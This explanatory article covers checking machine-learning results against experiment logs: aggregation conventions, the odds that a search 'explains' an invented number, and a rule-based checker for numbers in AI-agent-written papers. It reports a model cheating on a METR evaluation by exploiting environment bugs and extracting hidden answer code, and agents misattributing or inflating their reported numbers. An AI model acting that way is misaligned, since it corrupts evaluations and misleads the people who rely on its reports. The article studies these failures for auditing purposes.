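# Checking reported machine-learning numbers against logs without excusing invented ones

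## How one set of experiment logs yields many numbers

Checking a machine-learning result against its logs means recomputing a number in a paper from the records of the experiments. The auditor, which may be a reviewer, another laboratory or a program, looks for a computation on the logs that reproduces the reported number. Sometimes this *reconciliation* is straightforward. More often the number summarises several experiments, there are many respectable ways to summarise them, and the authors did not write down which one they used. The auditor then has to try a few, and an auditor who tries enough of them will reproduce almost any number, including an invented one.

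Logs matter more as other evidence gets scarcer. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five large conferences they examined. They propose that authors submit their experiment logs with the paper and that reviewers mark the logs as consistent with it, inconclusive or inconsistent, which requires someone to decide what "consistent" means.

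### Runs, seeds, checkpoints and logs

Microsoft's *View training results with MLflow runs* defines a *run* as a single execution of model code. In a typical training run, the program starts with random model parameters, adjusts them many thousands of times using training data, and measures the model's performance on data set aside for that purpose.

Much of this depends on chance. In the experiments of *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026), the *seed*, the number that starts the program's random-number generator, can affect which examples the program draws, the starting values and the order of training. Researchers therefore repeat a run with several seeds, and the results can differ enough to reverse a conclusion. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of self-improvement methods for models, reports that a majority-vote method changed accuracy by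 +0.040 with one seed, −0.028 with the next and −0.010 with the third. The direction of the change still varied by seed when all three were scored on the same 175 problems.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved partway through training. One run can produce dozens, each with its own score. The *configuration file* holds a run's settings, such as the dataset, the number of training steps and the seed. The *log* is the record that the run writes as it goes. According to the manual for MLflow, a common logging tool, each run's record holds parameters, metrics, start and end times, and output files such as the model itself. An *aggregate* is one number computed from several logged values, such as the mean score over five seeds.

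### A small table

The following table uses made-up data. Each of the five runs, with seeds a to e, has a score out of 100 on each of three datasets. The last column shows the numbers printed in the imaginary paper.

| Dataset | a | b | c | d | e | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 73.1 | 71.5 | 72.5 ± 1.1 |
| B | 63.1 | 64.9 | 62.7 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 63.7 ± 0.9 |
| C | 80.3 | 79.1 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 79.5 | 80.1 ± 0.8 |

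For dataset A, the mean of all five scores is 71.8, the median is 71.5 and the maximum is 73.1. Without the worst run, the mean is 72.15. The mean of the best three runs is 72.47, which rounds to the paper's 72.5.

The "±" has three common meanings. The squared distances of the five scores from their mean add up to 5.10. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives the sample standard deviation, 1.1, which estimates how much runs of this kind vary. Dividing by five instead gives the population standard deviation, 1.0, which describes only these five runs. The standard error, 0.5, is the sample standard deviation divided by the square root of five, and it measures how uncertain the mean is.

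For B and C, the paper reports the mean and sample standard deviation of all five runs. The 1.1 reported for A also matches the sample standard deviation of all five runs, but the 72.5 doesn't match their mean. It matches the mean of the best three runs, which have a sample standard deviation of 0.9, not 1.1.

### The choices that make up a convention

A *convention* is a complete rule for turning logged values into a reported number. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) defines a "reporting rule" for tests of AI agents in nearly the same way, as the procedure for turning the records of an agent's attempts into a score. An auditor has to specify at least eight choices before a convention is complete.

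The first choice is which seeds to include. Selecting only the best run takes a few lines of code, and a sample query in the MLflow manual returns the run with the lowest validation loss in an experiment. Authors do not always make clear whether they selected runs this way. In its checklist answers, *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) describes the same table as containing both "averages over three seeds" and "the best results of each method across these seeds", which are different numbers unless all the seeds give the same result.

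A score also depends on how the evaluation counts runs that crashed, timed out or returned nothing. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found none that shows the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. Most drop such runs without a visible count, and some include them in the score. The effect can be modest. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, two systems built on the same GPT-4o model differ by 15.6 points if a missing answer counts as a failure, and by 13.3 if only submitted answers count. One system left 50 tasks unanswered, and the other left four.

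The checkpoint and the data split (the division of the data into parts for training, for choosing among models and for the final test) are hard to separate, because authors use one part of the data to pick the checkpoint and another, ideally, to score it. *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) compares four rules on the same saved training runs:

- take the checkpoint that does best on the very data used for scoring;
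- take the one that does best on a different pool of test data;
- take the one that does best on separate validation data;
- always take the last.

The first rule can never score below the second in that design, since it takes the maximum on the data that supplies the score.

The choice of checkpoint affects some results much more than others. In *TrialJev* (2026), a system for matching patients to clinical trials, one training run has an accuracy of 75.18% at step 200 and 75.48% at step 400, a difference well inside the margin of error. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) found a much larger effect in software that detects intrusions into computer systems. When they stopped using the test labels to choose checkpoints, a summary score for detecting attacks fell by 0.16 to 0.33, even though the trained models were unchanged.

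An author can also choose whether an average gives equal weight to every item or to every group. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) has an example with 100 observations in three classes, 80 of them classified correctly. Pooling the items gives a recall (the share of true cases found) of 80.0%. Averaging the recalls of the three classes gives a lower figure, 74.4%, because the model finds only half of one class.

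The other choice is whether to average the scores from separate runs or datasets, or to add up their raw counts and compute one score from the totals. Suppose one detector raises 10 alarms, 9 of them correct, and a second raises 90, also with 9 correct. The mean of their precisions is 0.50, but the precision of the pooled alarms is 18 out of 100, or 0.18. The mlscorecheck package, which tests reported scores, has separate functions for the two methods, and its documentation page *Preliminaries* treats both as established practice. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, showed that researchers also use two different formulas for "macro F1", a standard summary of precision and recall over classes. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and can rank the same classifiers differently.

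Spread is the seventh choice, and authors have only gradually begun to report it. In graph machine learning, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found standard deviations in 36.4% of papers from 2017 and in roughly 80% since 2022. The NeurIPS author checklist, which *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces, calls for authors to make clear whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and what variation it captures.

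Standard deviations can be computed over different sets of results, even within one project. Some summaries from the project behind *Low-Rank Prompt Learning* compute them over three seed averages, while others use 21 separate combinations of dataset and seed, so differences between datasets increase the result. *PulseBound* (2026), on forecasting heartbeats, has a good reason to use two rules in one comparison. It trained its own system from scratch with three seeds and then adapted each copy with three more, so it averages within each original seed before computing the spread. For rival systems it had only the released model, so it uses the three adaptation seeds directly. The paper discloses this, but an auditor who missed the disclosure and applied one formula to every row could find errors in a correct table.

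Finally, rounding can change the reported number. The 72.47 for dataset A becomes 72.5 when rounded to one decimal and 72.4 when cut off after one decimal. The mlscorecheck documentation accounts for this with a tolerance. If an accuracy is reported as 0.9489, the true value lies within 0.00005 of it if it was rounded to the nearest value, and within 0.0001 if it may have been rounded always up or always down.

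None of these choices is exotic, but they multiply. Allow five ways of choosing and averaging seeds (the five computed above for A), two treatments of failed runs, four checkpoint rules, two data splits, two weightings, two orders of scoring and averaging, three spreads and two kinds of rounding. The product is

5 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 1,920

conventions for a single cell. If each of the three cells may have its own, there are 1,920³, or about seven billion, ways to explain the table. Plenty of these are silly, and plenty of others lead to the same printed value, so the number of conventions is far larger than the number of values a search can reach. Still, an auditor who starts trying them without a list is not going to run out.

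### When the scoring itself is in dispute

The individual scores are often open to argument too. Moon and colleagues took 994 alarms from one intrusion detector and scored them in two ways against the same list of attack targets. Only seven alarms fell on a listed target, a precision of 0.007. Under the scoring in the detector's own code, which also gives credit for activity within two steps of a target, the precision is 0.938. That scoring also changes the denominator, so the higher figure is not the share of alarms that were right.

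The choice of scoring rule affects some tests more than others. When Masters and colleagues re-scored saved outputs under different public rules, results on a programming test and a science quiz changed by one point or less. The pass rate for entries to data-science competitions fell by 20.9 points, from 34.2% when a pass meant beating the median competitor to 13.3% when it meant winning gold.

The widest honest variation among recent cases comes from a test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, set out to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a human would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The model cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids,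 more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gives an estimate of 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks are left with no data. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

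So one set of attempts can yield figures that differ more than twentyfold without anyone inventing a number. This case is harmless because METR published all three figures with the rule behind each. If METR had published only "71 hours", without the rule, a reader with the logs would have tried the standard rule first, got 11.3 hours, and had reason to suspect that the published number was invented.

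### Two ways for an auditor to be wrong

That suspicion would have been the first of two errors an auditor can make, accusing an honest author who left a convention unstated. An *undisclosed convention* reproduces the reported numbers but isn't stated in the paper. Leaving it out can be careless, or worse if the convention makes the result look better, but the numbers did come from the experiments. The opposite error is to excuse a *fabricated number*, a reported value that no run or computation produced, because some convention happens to give the same value.

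The 72.5 reported for dataset A could lead an auditor into either error. An auditor who tries only the mean gets 71.8 and may call the number false, even if the authors averaged their best three runs without saying so. An auditor who also tries the best three finds a match and accepts the number. But that auditor would also have accepted 71.5 or 73.1, so the match is weak evidence that anyone computed 72.5 that way. Trying more conventions makes an auditor less likely to reject a real number but more likely to accept an invented one.

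*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels for 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI agents with the verdicts of an automatic checker that certifies a number only when it can identify the source. The annotators could trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another, so treating "not certified" as "false" would have produced more wrong accusations than right ones.

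A lenient check, which tested only whether a value occurs somewhere in the agent's files, had the opposite problem. It accepted 87 to 95% of the *misattributed numbers*, which are real logged values reported for the wrong experiment, metric, run or statistic. Because these values were not invented, that rate does not measure how often an auditor would excuse a fabricated number. To measure that, one has to run the search on numbers known to be wrong and count how many it finds an explanation for.

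## How often a free search explains an invented number

In a *free search*, an auditor may explain each cell of a table by a different convention. The chance that an invented number can be explained this way depends on the search's *coverage*, the share of plausible reported values that at least one candidate convention would reproduce. A reader can work out the coverage for the constructed table with a calculator.

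The five seeds on dataset A scored 71.2, 72.8, 70.4, 73.1 and 71.5. Any average of these scores must lie between 70.4 and 73.1, so a careful person inventing an average would choose a number in that range. The range contains 28 values with one decimal place, including its endpoints.

### Counting the values within reach

Ten conventions that would surprise no reviewer reach six of the 28 values:

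- 71.2 is the first seed alone.
- 71.5 is the median, the last seed alone, the mean of the first three seeds, and the mean without the best run.
- 71.8 is the mean of all five, and the mean without the best and worst runs.
- 72.2 is the mean without the worst run.
- 72.5 is the mean of the best three runs.
- 73.1 is the best run.

That is a coverage of 6/28, or 21%.

Each of the ten is the mean of some subset of the seeds (the median of five scores is just the middle one). Five seeds have 31 non-empty subsets, and few auditors would set out to try them all. But it's easy to drift there. Perhaps seed c crashed, or seed e ran on different hardware, or only three runs had finished by the deadline. Every subset has some story of this kind behind it. The 31 means, rounded to one decimal with exact halves going up, are these:

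| Value | Seeds averaged | Value | Seeds averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.4 | c | 71.9 | ade, abcd |
| 70.8 | ac | 72.0 | ab, bcde |
| 71.0 | ce, ace | 72.1 | bcd |
| 71.2 | a | 72.2 | ad, be, abde |
| 71.4 | ae | 72.3 | de |
| 71.5 | e, abc, abce | 72.4 | abd |
| 71.6 | bc, acd, bce, acde | 72.5 | bde |
| 71.7 | cde | 72.8 | b |
| 71.8 | cd, abe, abcde | 73.0 | bd |
| | | 73.1 | d |

The subsets reach 19 of the 28 values, including every value from 71.4 to 72.5. They miss only 70.5, 70.6, 70.7, 70.9, 71.1, 71.3, 72.6, 72.7 and 72.9. This search varies only the choice of seeds, though an auditor could also vary the checkpoints, the data splits and how failed runs are treated.

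### The chance that an invented table passes

Suppose that someone invents a value for A and is equally likely to pick any of the 28. It passes the search over subsets with probability 19/28, or 68%. If the person also invents B and C independently, and each of those cells also has 28 plausible values and the same coverage, all three pass with probability

(19/28)³ = 0.31.

So the audit would find an explanation for every cell in nearly a third of wholly invented tables. That share would fall below 1% only if each table had at least 12 invented cells.

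Assuming equal coverage makes the search look slightly better than it is. B's seeds span only 23 one-decimal values, and the subsets reach 17 of them. C's seeds span 20, and the subsets reach 16. With the real counts, the probability that all three invented cells pass is 40%.

A *table-wide rule* changes the arithmetic. It requires one convention to reproduce every cell of the table, or of a marked block of it. Take one subset, say a, b and d. Applied to the logs, it produces exactly one value for A, one for B and one for C. An invented table matches all three with probability 1/28³, or 1 in 21,952. There are 31 subsets, so the probability that at least one of them matches the whole table is at most

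31/28³ = 0.0014, or 0.14%.

The general form, for K conventions, N equally likely values per cell and m independent cells, is

P(an invented table passes) ≤ K/N^m.

The bound adds up the chances of K accidental matches, one for each convention. It holds however similar the conventions are, because overlap between them can only lower the true probability. The invented values, however, must be independent. If the cells have different numbers of plausible values, the product of those numbers replaces N^m. With the real ranges of A, B and C, the bound is 31/(28 × 23 × 20), or 0.24%.

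In a free search, the auditor may choose a different convention for each cell, so the number of available explanations is K^m instead of K. This number grows as fast as the number of possible tables, so a longer table helps much less against a free search than against a table-wide rule. Even with the 1,920 conventions counted earlier, requiring one convention to explain the whole table lowers the bound to 8.7% for three cells and 0.3% for four.

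Counting K takes some care because choosing runs by name and choosing them by rank reach the same 19 values in a single cell but are different conventions across a table. For example, "seeds b, d and e" and "the best three runs" both give 72.5 for dataset A, but on C the best three runs are a, c and d. An auditor who allows both kinds of choice has 61 conventions, counting the mean of all five runs once because it belongs to both families. The bound then rises to 0.28%.

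The bound K/N^m also assumes that every cell in the table is invented, and it can be badly misleading for a paper with one invented cell among real ones. Suppose B and C are the honest means of all five seeds, 63.7 and 80.1. Of the 31 subsets, only the full set reproduces both, so the honest cells fix the convention and an invented value for A passes with probability 1/28, or 3.6%. That is 25 times the 0.14% for a wholly invented table, though still far below 68%. If the auditor then allows one exception to the rule, for whichever cell doesn't fit, the probability that the invented value passes returns to 19/28, or 68%.

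### What a match is worth

A match is evidence of honesty only if it is more likely when the author was honest than when the number was invented. The *likelihood ratio*, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures the strength of that evidence.

Suppose the paper states that each number is the mean of all five seeds. If the logs are complete, an honest number is certain to match the recomputed value, while an invented one matches 1 time in 28, so the likelihood ratio is 28 to 1 in favour of honesty. Now suppose the paper doesn't state which seeds were averaged, and the auditor finds a match among the 31 possible subsets. An honest number is still certain to match if it is the mean of some subset, but an invented one now matches 19 times in 28, so the ratio falls to 28/19, or about 1.5 to 1. An auditor who started at even odds would end up 97% sure of honesty in the first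 case and 60% sure in the second.

| How the match came about | One cell | Three cells |
|---|---|---|
| The paper stated the convention | 28 to 1 | 21,952 to 1 |
| One subset out of 31, the same for every cell | 1.5 to 1 | at least 708 to 1 |
| Any subset for any cell | 1.5 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |

The 1.5 is an average over all the values that could have matched, and some matches are weaker evidence of honesty than others. Only one subset gives 72.5, while four give 71.6. If honest authors chose among the 31 subsets at random, they would print 72.5 once in 31 times, and an inventor would print it once in 28. The match would then count slightly against honesty, at 0.9 to 1, whereas a match at 71.6 would favour honesty by 3.6 to 1. But authors don't choose at random. Most average every run, so most other subsets have a probability below 1/31. The best three runs probably have a higher probability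 than that, because authors have a motive to select them, but an inventor has the same motive to print a high number.

A shorter *candidate list*, the set of conventions that an auditor writes down before the comparison, makes a match stronger evidence of honesty. With the ten ordinary conventions, the ratio for one cell is 28/6, or 4.7 to 1, if the list is sure to include the honest convention. If the list covers only nine honest authors in ten, the ratio is 4.2 to 1, and the tenth author fails the check only because they computed the number in an unusual way. On these figures, a failure to match is evidence against honesty at about 8 to 1, which is far from proof.

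### The same account in bits

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities, so picking one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits. Choosing one of 31 subsets takes 5.0 bits, while matching one of 28 equally likely values provides 4.8. For a single cell, the auditor therefore puts slightly more information into choosing the convention than the match provides.

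With three cells and one convention, the auditor spends 5.0 bits and gains 14.4. The difference, about 9.5 bits, is the 708 to 1 of the table written as a power of two. With a new convention for each cell, the cost is 14.9 bits against the same gain of 14.4, so the explanation is longer than the data that it explains. (The free search still had a likelihood ratio of 3.2 to 1, or 1.7 bits. Counting conventions overstates its cost, because several of them lead to the same value.)

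Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, use the same kind of accounting for graphs. Their software reads the coordinates of plotted points from the drawing instructions in a PDF. To judge whether two figures could contain the same points by chance, they bound the probability that all n points would agree if the two sets were unrelated. If each coordinate carries b bits, the bound is 2^(−2nb), because each point has two coordinates. For 20 points at 10 bits per coordinate, this is 2^(−400), or about 10^(−120).

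Every point has to agree because a single match can easily be an accident. At 10 bits per coordinate, a given point matches by accident about once in a million times, which is not so rare for someone scanning a large collection of papers. Each added point makes it more likely that at least one matches and less likely that they all do. The same is true of a table, but a table holds far less information. The three cells of the constructed table hold 14.4 bits in total, less than one plotted point, so the five bits used to choose a convention are about a third of the total.

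### Multiple comparisons and Occam bounds

Statisticians know the one-cell problem as multiple comparisons: a researcher who runs many tests, each with a small chance of a false alarm, will probably get at least one false alarm. If each of the 31 conventions gave one of the 28 values independently and at random, the probability that at least one would match a given invented value is 1 − (27/28)^31, or 67.6%. The counted coverage is 67.9%, so in this example the 31 subsets match an invented value about as often as 31 random guesses would. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the chance of a false alarm in one test by the number of tests. K/N^m is that correction applied to a whole table. For one cell it gives 31/28, which is more than 1 and so doesn't limit the probability at all.

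Learning theory has a bound of the same form. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) consider a program that searches for a rule consistent with a set of labelled examples. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases agrees with all m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If the program chooses from a class of |C| rules, the probability that any such rule agrees with all m examples is at most |C|(1 − ε)^m. More than (1/ε) ln(|C|/δ) examples therefore keep that probability below δ. Blumer and colleagues credit the result to earlier work by Vapnik and to their own *Occam's razor* (1987), which showed that a fast method for finding nearly the shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is enough for efficient learning.

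Their bound becomes the auditor's if "rule" is replaced with "convention", "example" with "cell", and 1 − ε with 1/N. With 31 rules, an error of 10% and a 1% risk of being fooled, the learner needs 81 examples. An auditor with 31 conventions needs three cells to get below the same risk, because a convention agrees with an invented cell only once in 28 times, whereas a rule with 10% error still agrees with nine examples out of ten.

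The counting argument works for any fixed list of 31 conventions, however complicated they are, so an auditor doesn't need to decide whether simple conventions are more likely to be true. The name "Occam" suggests that they are, but philosophers still argue about whether results like these support that. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) examines whether they justify any preference for simplicity. Simplicity helps in practice because there are fewer simple conventions than complicated ones, so a list restricted to simple ones stays short.

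Blumer and colleagues' theorem requires examples that are independent random draws. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* describes the setting as constrained, with noiseless, independent and identically distributed samples. The cells of a published table rarely meet these conditions.

### Where the bound fails

Many columns are computed from other columns. If the imaginary paper added an average over its three datasets, it would print 72.1, which follows from 72.5, 63.7 and 80.1 whether or not those numbers are real. An auditor who counted the average as a fourth independent cell would lower the bound from 0.14% to 0.005%, even though the average adds no evidence. The same applies to a column of gains over a baseline when the baseline is also in the table, and to an error rate printed beside the accuracy. The safe value of m is the number of cells an inventor would have had to make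 up separately.

Dependence can also come from how someone invents the numbers. A person who adds 0.7 to each true mean and reports 72.5, 64.4 and 80.8 has made one choice, not three. If ten such shifts are plausible, there are only ten possible tables, not the 21,952 in the denominator. In their study of papers by AI agents, Alfaqeeh and colleagues compute their main confidence intervals by resampling whole papers rather than single claims, because claims within one paper are correlated.

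The number of printed digits matters even more. The table below shows the search over subsets on dataset A again, with the same range of scores but different rounding. The last two columns show what the results would be for three cells like A.

| Decimals printed | Plausible values | Values reached | One invented cell passes | Three pass, free search | Three pass, one subset for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
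| 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% | at most 48% |
| 1 | 28 | 19 | 68% | 31% | at most 0.14% |
| 2 | 271 | 28 | 10% | 0.1% | at most 0.0002% |

With whole numbers, a free search can't reject any value between the lowest and highest seed results, and even the table-wide rule accepts an invented number about half the time. Printing one more decimal in the constructed table would have made the free search reasonably reliable, even if that digit is meaningless as a measure of performance. People who build such checks exclude low-information numbers for this reason. Alfaqeeh and colleagues evaluate only values with at least two significant digits, since shorter ones match too many unrelated entries. Sun and Xiao exclude sequences such as 1, 2, … 10, which two unrelated graphs can easily share.

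If the auditor thinks of a convention only after seeing the mismatch, K has to include every convention that the auditor would have accepted under some other mismatch. Suppose the ten ordinary conventions fail, and the auditor then notices that seeds b, d and e explain A while all five explain B and C. K is now more than 11, because if the paper had printed 72.4 for A, the auditor would have noticed a, b and d instead. If the auditor was prepared to accept any subset of seeds for any dataset, there are 31³, or 29,791, conventions, which is more than the 21,952 possible tables. The bound is then above 1, so the match gives no evidence about whether the table is real.

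This is the main reason for writing the candidate list first. Once the auditor has seen the gap between 71.8 and 72.5, nobody can confidently reconstruct what else would have seemed reasonable. A convention found later can still be a good lead, and the authors may be able to confirm it from an old script, but the K of the original list doesn't apply to it.

The last assumption to fail is that an inventor picks all 28 values equally often. People who invent numbers want them to look right, and an AI agent writing a paper may have the real results in front of it. Suppose the inventor stays within 0.2 of the true mean in every cell, which leaves five values per cell and 125 possible tables. The free search accepts all 125, because every value near the centre of each of the three datasets is the mean of some subset. By direct count, six of the 125 tables match some subset under the table-wide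 rule. This is 4.8%, about 34 times the 0.14% that the bound gave for values spread over the whole range.

We can repair the bound by replacing 1/N with p, the probability of the value an inventor is most likely to print, which gives K × p^m. For this inventor, p is 1/5 and the repaired bound is 25%, which is above the true 4.8% but too loose to be of much use. In a real audit, the auditor also has to guess p, without knowing how the person or program would choose an invented number.

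An auditor can measure the acceptance rate by running the same search on *decoys*, which are values known to be wrong. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this with decoys close to the numbers in the papers, 88% of the decoys matched some value in the agents' files.

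## Looking numbers up in an agent's files

Those files come from a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 ideas for follow-up papers from ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories. Nine AI agents each submitted a paper with code and logs for every idea, 135 submissions in total. The agents were told from the start that every number in the paper had to trace to an entry in the logs.

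An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, failed 114 of the 135 submissions on integrity. In 85 of them, it found reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. The number of failures depends on the judge, though. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions by the same criteria, it passed 12 on integrity, while Astra had passed six of the same 30.

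The benchmark's judge checked each submission against a list of criteria, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted how often submissions failed each one. The code didn't match the paper in 52% of cases, and numbers weren't traceable in 38%. Hard-coded results, which a program prints without computing them, turned up in only 1%. Typically, a paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten seeds when nine had run. These papers describe something close to the work the agents did, which raises the question of whether their wrong numbers are also close to real ones.

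### Misattributed or invented

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers by hand. They developed their labelling rules on 184 numbers from ten submissions, then drew a held-out sample of 72 from eight other submissions.

| Label | What it means | First sample | Held-out sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity described | 112 | 46 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for something else | 35 | 12 |
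| Not found | No entry supports the value | 4 | 2 |
| Not a claim | A setting, or an error in extracting the number | 33 | 12 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 are labelled "wrong source". The samples overrepresent easily traced numbers, and after correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the wrong-source share at 81%. They conclude that misattribution is the typical failure in this benchmark and invention is the minority case. They don't call even the other six, labelled "not found", fabricated. Some of these quote earlier literature, and an agent may have computed others while writing and never saved them.

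The 47 wrong-source numbers are weaker evidence against invention than they look. By definition, these numbers occur somewhere in the files, but so did 88% of the decoys. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, and invented values matched as often as decoys, about 47 would still have appeared in the files.

The kind of entry that matched does favour misattribution over invention. One paper reported a fidelity (a measure of agreement between quantum states) of 0.9992 for its own method, but the files list 0.99920 as the baseline's final fidelity. Another reported an error of 0.045 that appears in the files as the standard deviation of a different run. An invented number would be unlikely to match the same metric in a neighbouring experiment. By contrast, the only match for one reported multiplier, 1.57, is a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which doesn't show where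 the multiplier came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe only a few of their matches as unrelated in this way, so their conclusion probably holds for these agents. But it depends on judging what each entry means, because a value can be in the files by coincidence.

Two of the study's own authors made those judgements. They both labelled 48 numbers and agreed on 45 of them, up from 41 before the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules. All the data come from one benchmark with 15 tasks, so other agents or fields may have a different mix of errors.

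### One seed reported as a mean over three

One kind of wrong-source number, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues call "wrong aggregation", is directly relevant to conventions. In these cases, a paper reported a mean error over three seeds, but the matching value in the files came from a single seed, or was an absolute error when the paper described a relative one.

The annotators could call this wrong because the paper stated its convention. Without the words "over three seeds", the same number would have been a real result for the quantity described, reported under an undisclosed convention that uses one seed. An auditor who ignored the text and searched the logs would find the single seed quickly, since "the first seed alone" is on any reasonable candidate list, and might accept the number on that basis. But a match with a convention that the paper contradicts is evidence of an error. The agent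 may have copied the wrong line, or written the sentence before the other seeds finished, or picked the seed it liked best. (The last of these resembles InnovationEval, a test in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best.)

In this case, a plain lookup can accept a wrong number and reject a correct one. Suppose the imaginary paper had printed 71.2 for dataset A and described it as the mean of five seeds. A lookup would accept 71.2 because the log contains it as the score of seed a. The true mean is 71.8, which a lookup would reject because it isn't among the five logged scores. A lookup also rejects the paper's actual values, 72.5, 63.7 and 80.1, because none of them is among the 15 logged scores, even though two are correct means.

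Fabrication rates also depend on how "fabrication" is defined. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent to check 6,978 claims from 144 AI-generated papers and reported a fabrication rate of 21.2%. They count any mismatch between a paper and its code or results as fabrication, so a single seed reported as a mean would qualify. Of the 206 claims they label "result fabrication", 85.9% conflict with stored logs or other saved files, and such a conflict can arise from misattribution as easily as from invention. In one example that looks more like invention, a paper claims a change of about 10 percentage points, but the results file records 2.2 and no file supports the larger figure. Another 28.8% of claims receive a separate verdict of "unverifiable". The 21.2% rate and the few "not found" values in the other study measure different things, and neither is a rate of fabrication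 in the narrow sense of numbers that nothing produced.

### How the checker decides

Because a matching value alone is weak evidence, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also requires the value to come from the right place. The program uses fixed rules rather than a language model, so anyone can rerun it and get the same verdicts.

The program first collects as claims all numbers in the paper that have a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It skips other whole numbers, most of which are counts or years. It stores each claim with the surrounding text or, for a number in a table, with the row label, column header and caption.

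The evidence is every number in the result files that the agent's programs wrote. Code, notes and the paper don't count, because an agent's prose isn't evidence that an experiment took place. While labelling the first sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues noticed that the checking program was indexing a plain-text copy of the paper, which let the paper count as evidence for its own numbers, and they removed the copy.

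An entry matches a claim if the two differ by no more than half a unit in the claim's last printed digit. For a percentage, the program also multiplies the entry by 100, so 0.0804 matches 8.04%. It then discards matches from bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 numbers or tables of more than 200 rows, because a summary figure rarely comes from a dump of raw values.

The remaining matches get a score for how well their labels fit the claim:

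s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

Here C is the set of content words around the claim, and E is the set of words in the entry's label and file path. The numerator is the number of words the two sets share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of words in either. Suppose a sentence has eight content words, the entry has five, and they share four. The union has nine words, and the score is 4/√(9 × 8), or 0.47. If a sentence has 20 content words and shares only two with the same entry, the score is 2/√(23 × 20), or 0.09. Dividing by the union lowers the scores of long, generic labels, which share a word or two with almost any sentence. The claim's score is that of its best-matching entry.

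A high score can still be an accident, especially in a file full of similar results with similar labels. So the program repeats the scoring for ten decoys. Each decoy keeps the words of the claim but changes its value by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units of the last digit, up or down. The claim's *p-value* is its rank among them:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the claim) / 11

If no decoy scores as high, p is 1/11, or 0.09. If one does, p is 0.18.

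The program certifies a claim if s is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1, so a single tie with a decoy prevents certification. A claim with no match outside the bulk data is "untraced". Every other claim is "unattributed", which means the value is there but the program can't confirm that it is the right one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed both thresholds before they labelled any claims.

In one of two examples, a paper reports that an entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. The number matches two entries, and the better match is labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and has the value 0.87487. It scores 0.38, higher than any of the decoys, whose values range from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The program certifies the claim, and the annotators agreed that it was traceable.

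Another paper reports a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a component that compresses sensor readings. That value matches 24 entries, so a plain lookup accepts it. But the best-scoring entry is a setting in a training configuration, and its score of 0.11 is just below the threshold, so the program leaves the claim unattributed. The annotators labelled it "wrong source".

### Which step stops which error

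Alfaqeeh and colleagues also measured the program with some of its steps switched off. The first two columns of results below use the 211 labelled numbers that were real claims. The last column uses a separate decoy for each of 1,351 claims, seven units above the printed value. The p-value calculation does not use these decoys.

| Rule | Traceable claims accepted, of 158 | Unsupported claims accepted, of 53 | Decoys accepted |
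|---|---|---|---|
| The value occurs anywhere | 158 | 50 | 87.4% |
| The same, without bulk data | 158 | 48 | 71.7% |
| Context score added | 95 | 8 | 18.9% |
| Decoy test without a score threshold | 104 | 16 | 3.8% |
| Context score and decoy test | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |

Plain lookup accepts 50 of the 53 unsupported claims. Of the 53, 47 are wrong-source numbers and six are "not found" values, for which the annotators could find no source. The lookup must therefore have matched at least three of the "not found" values to some entry.

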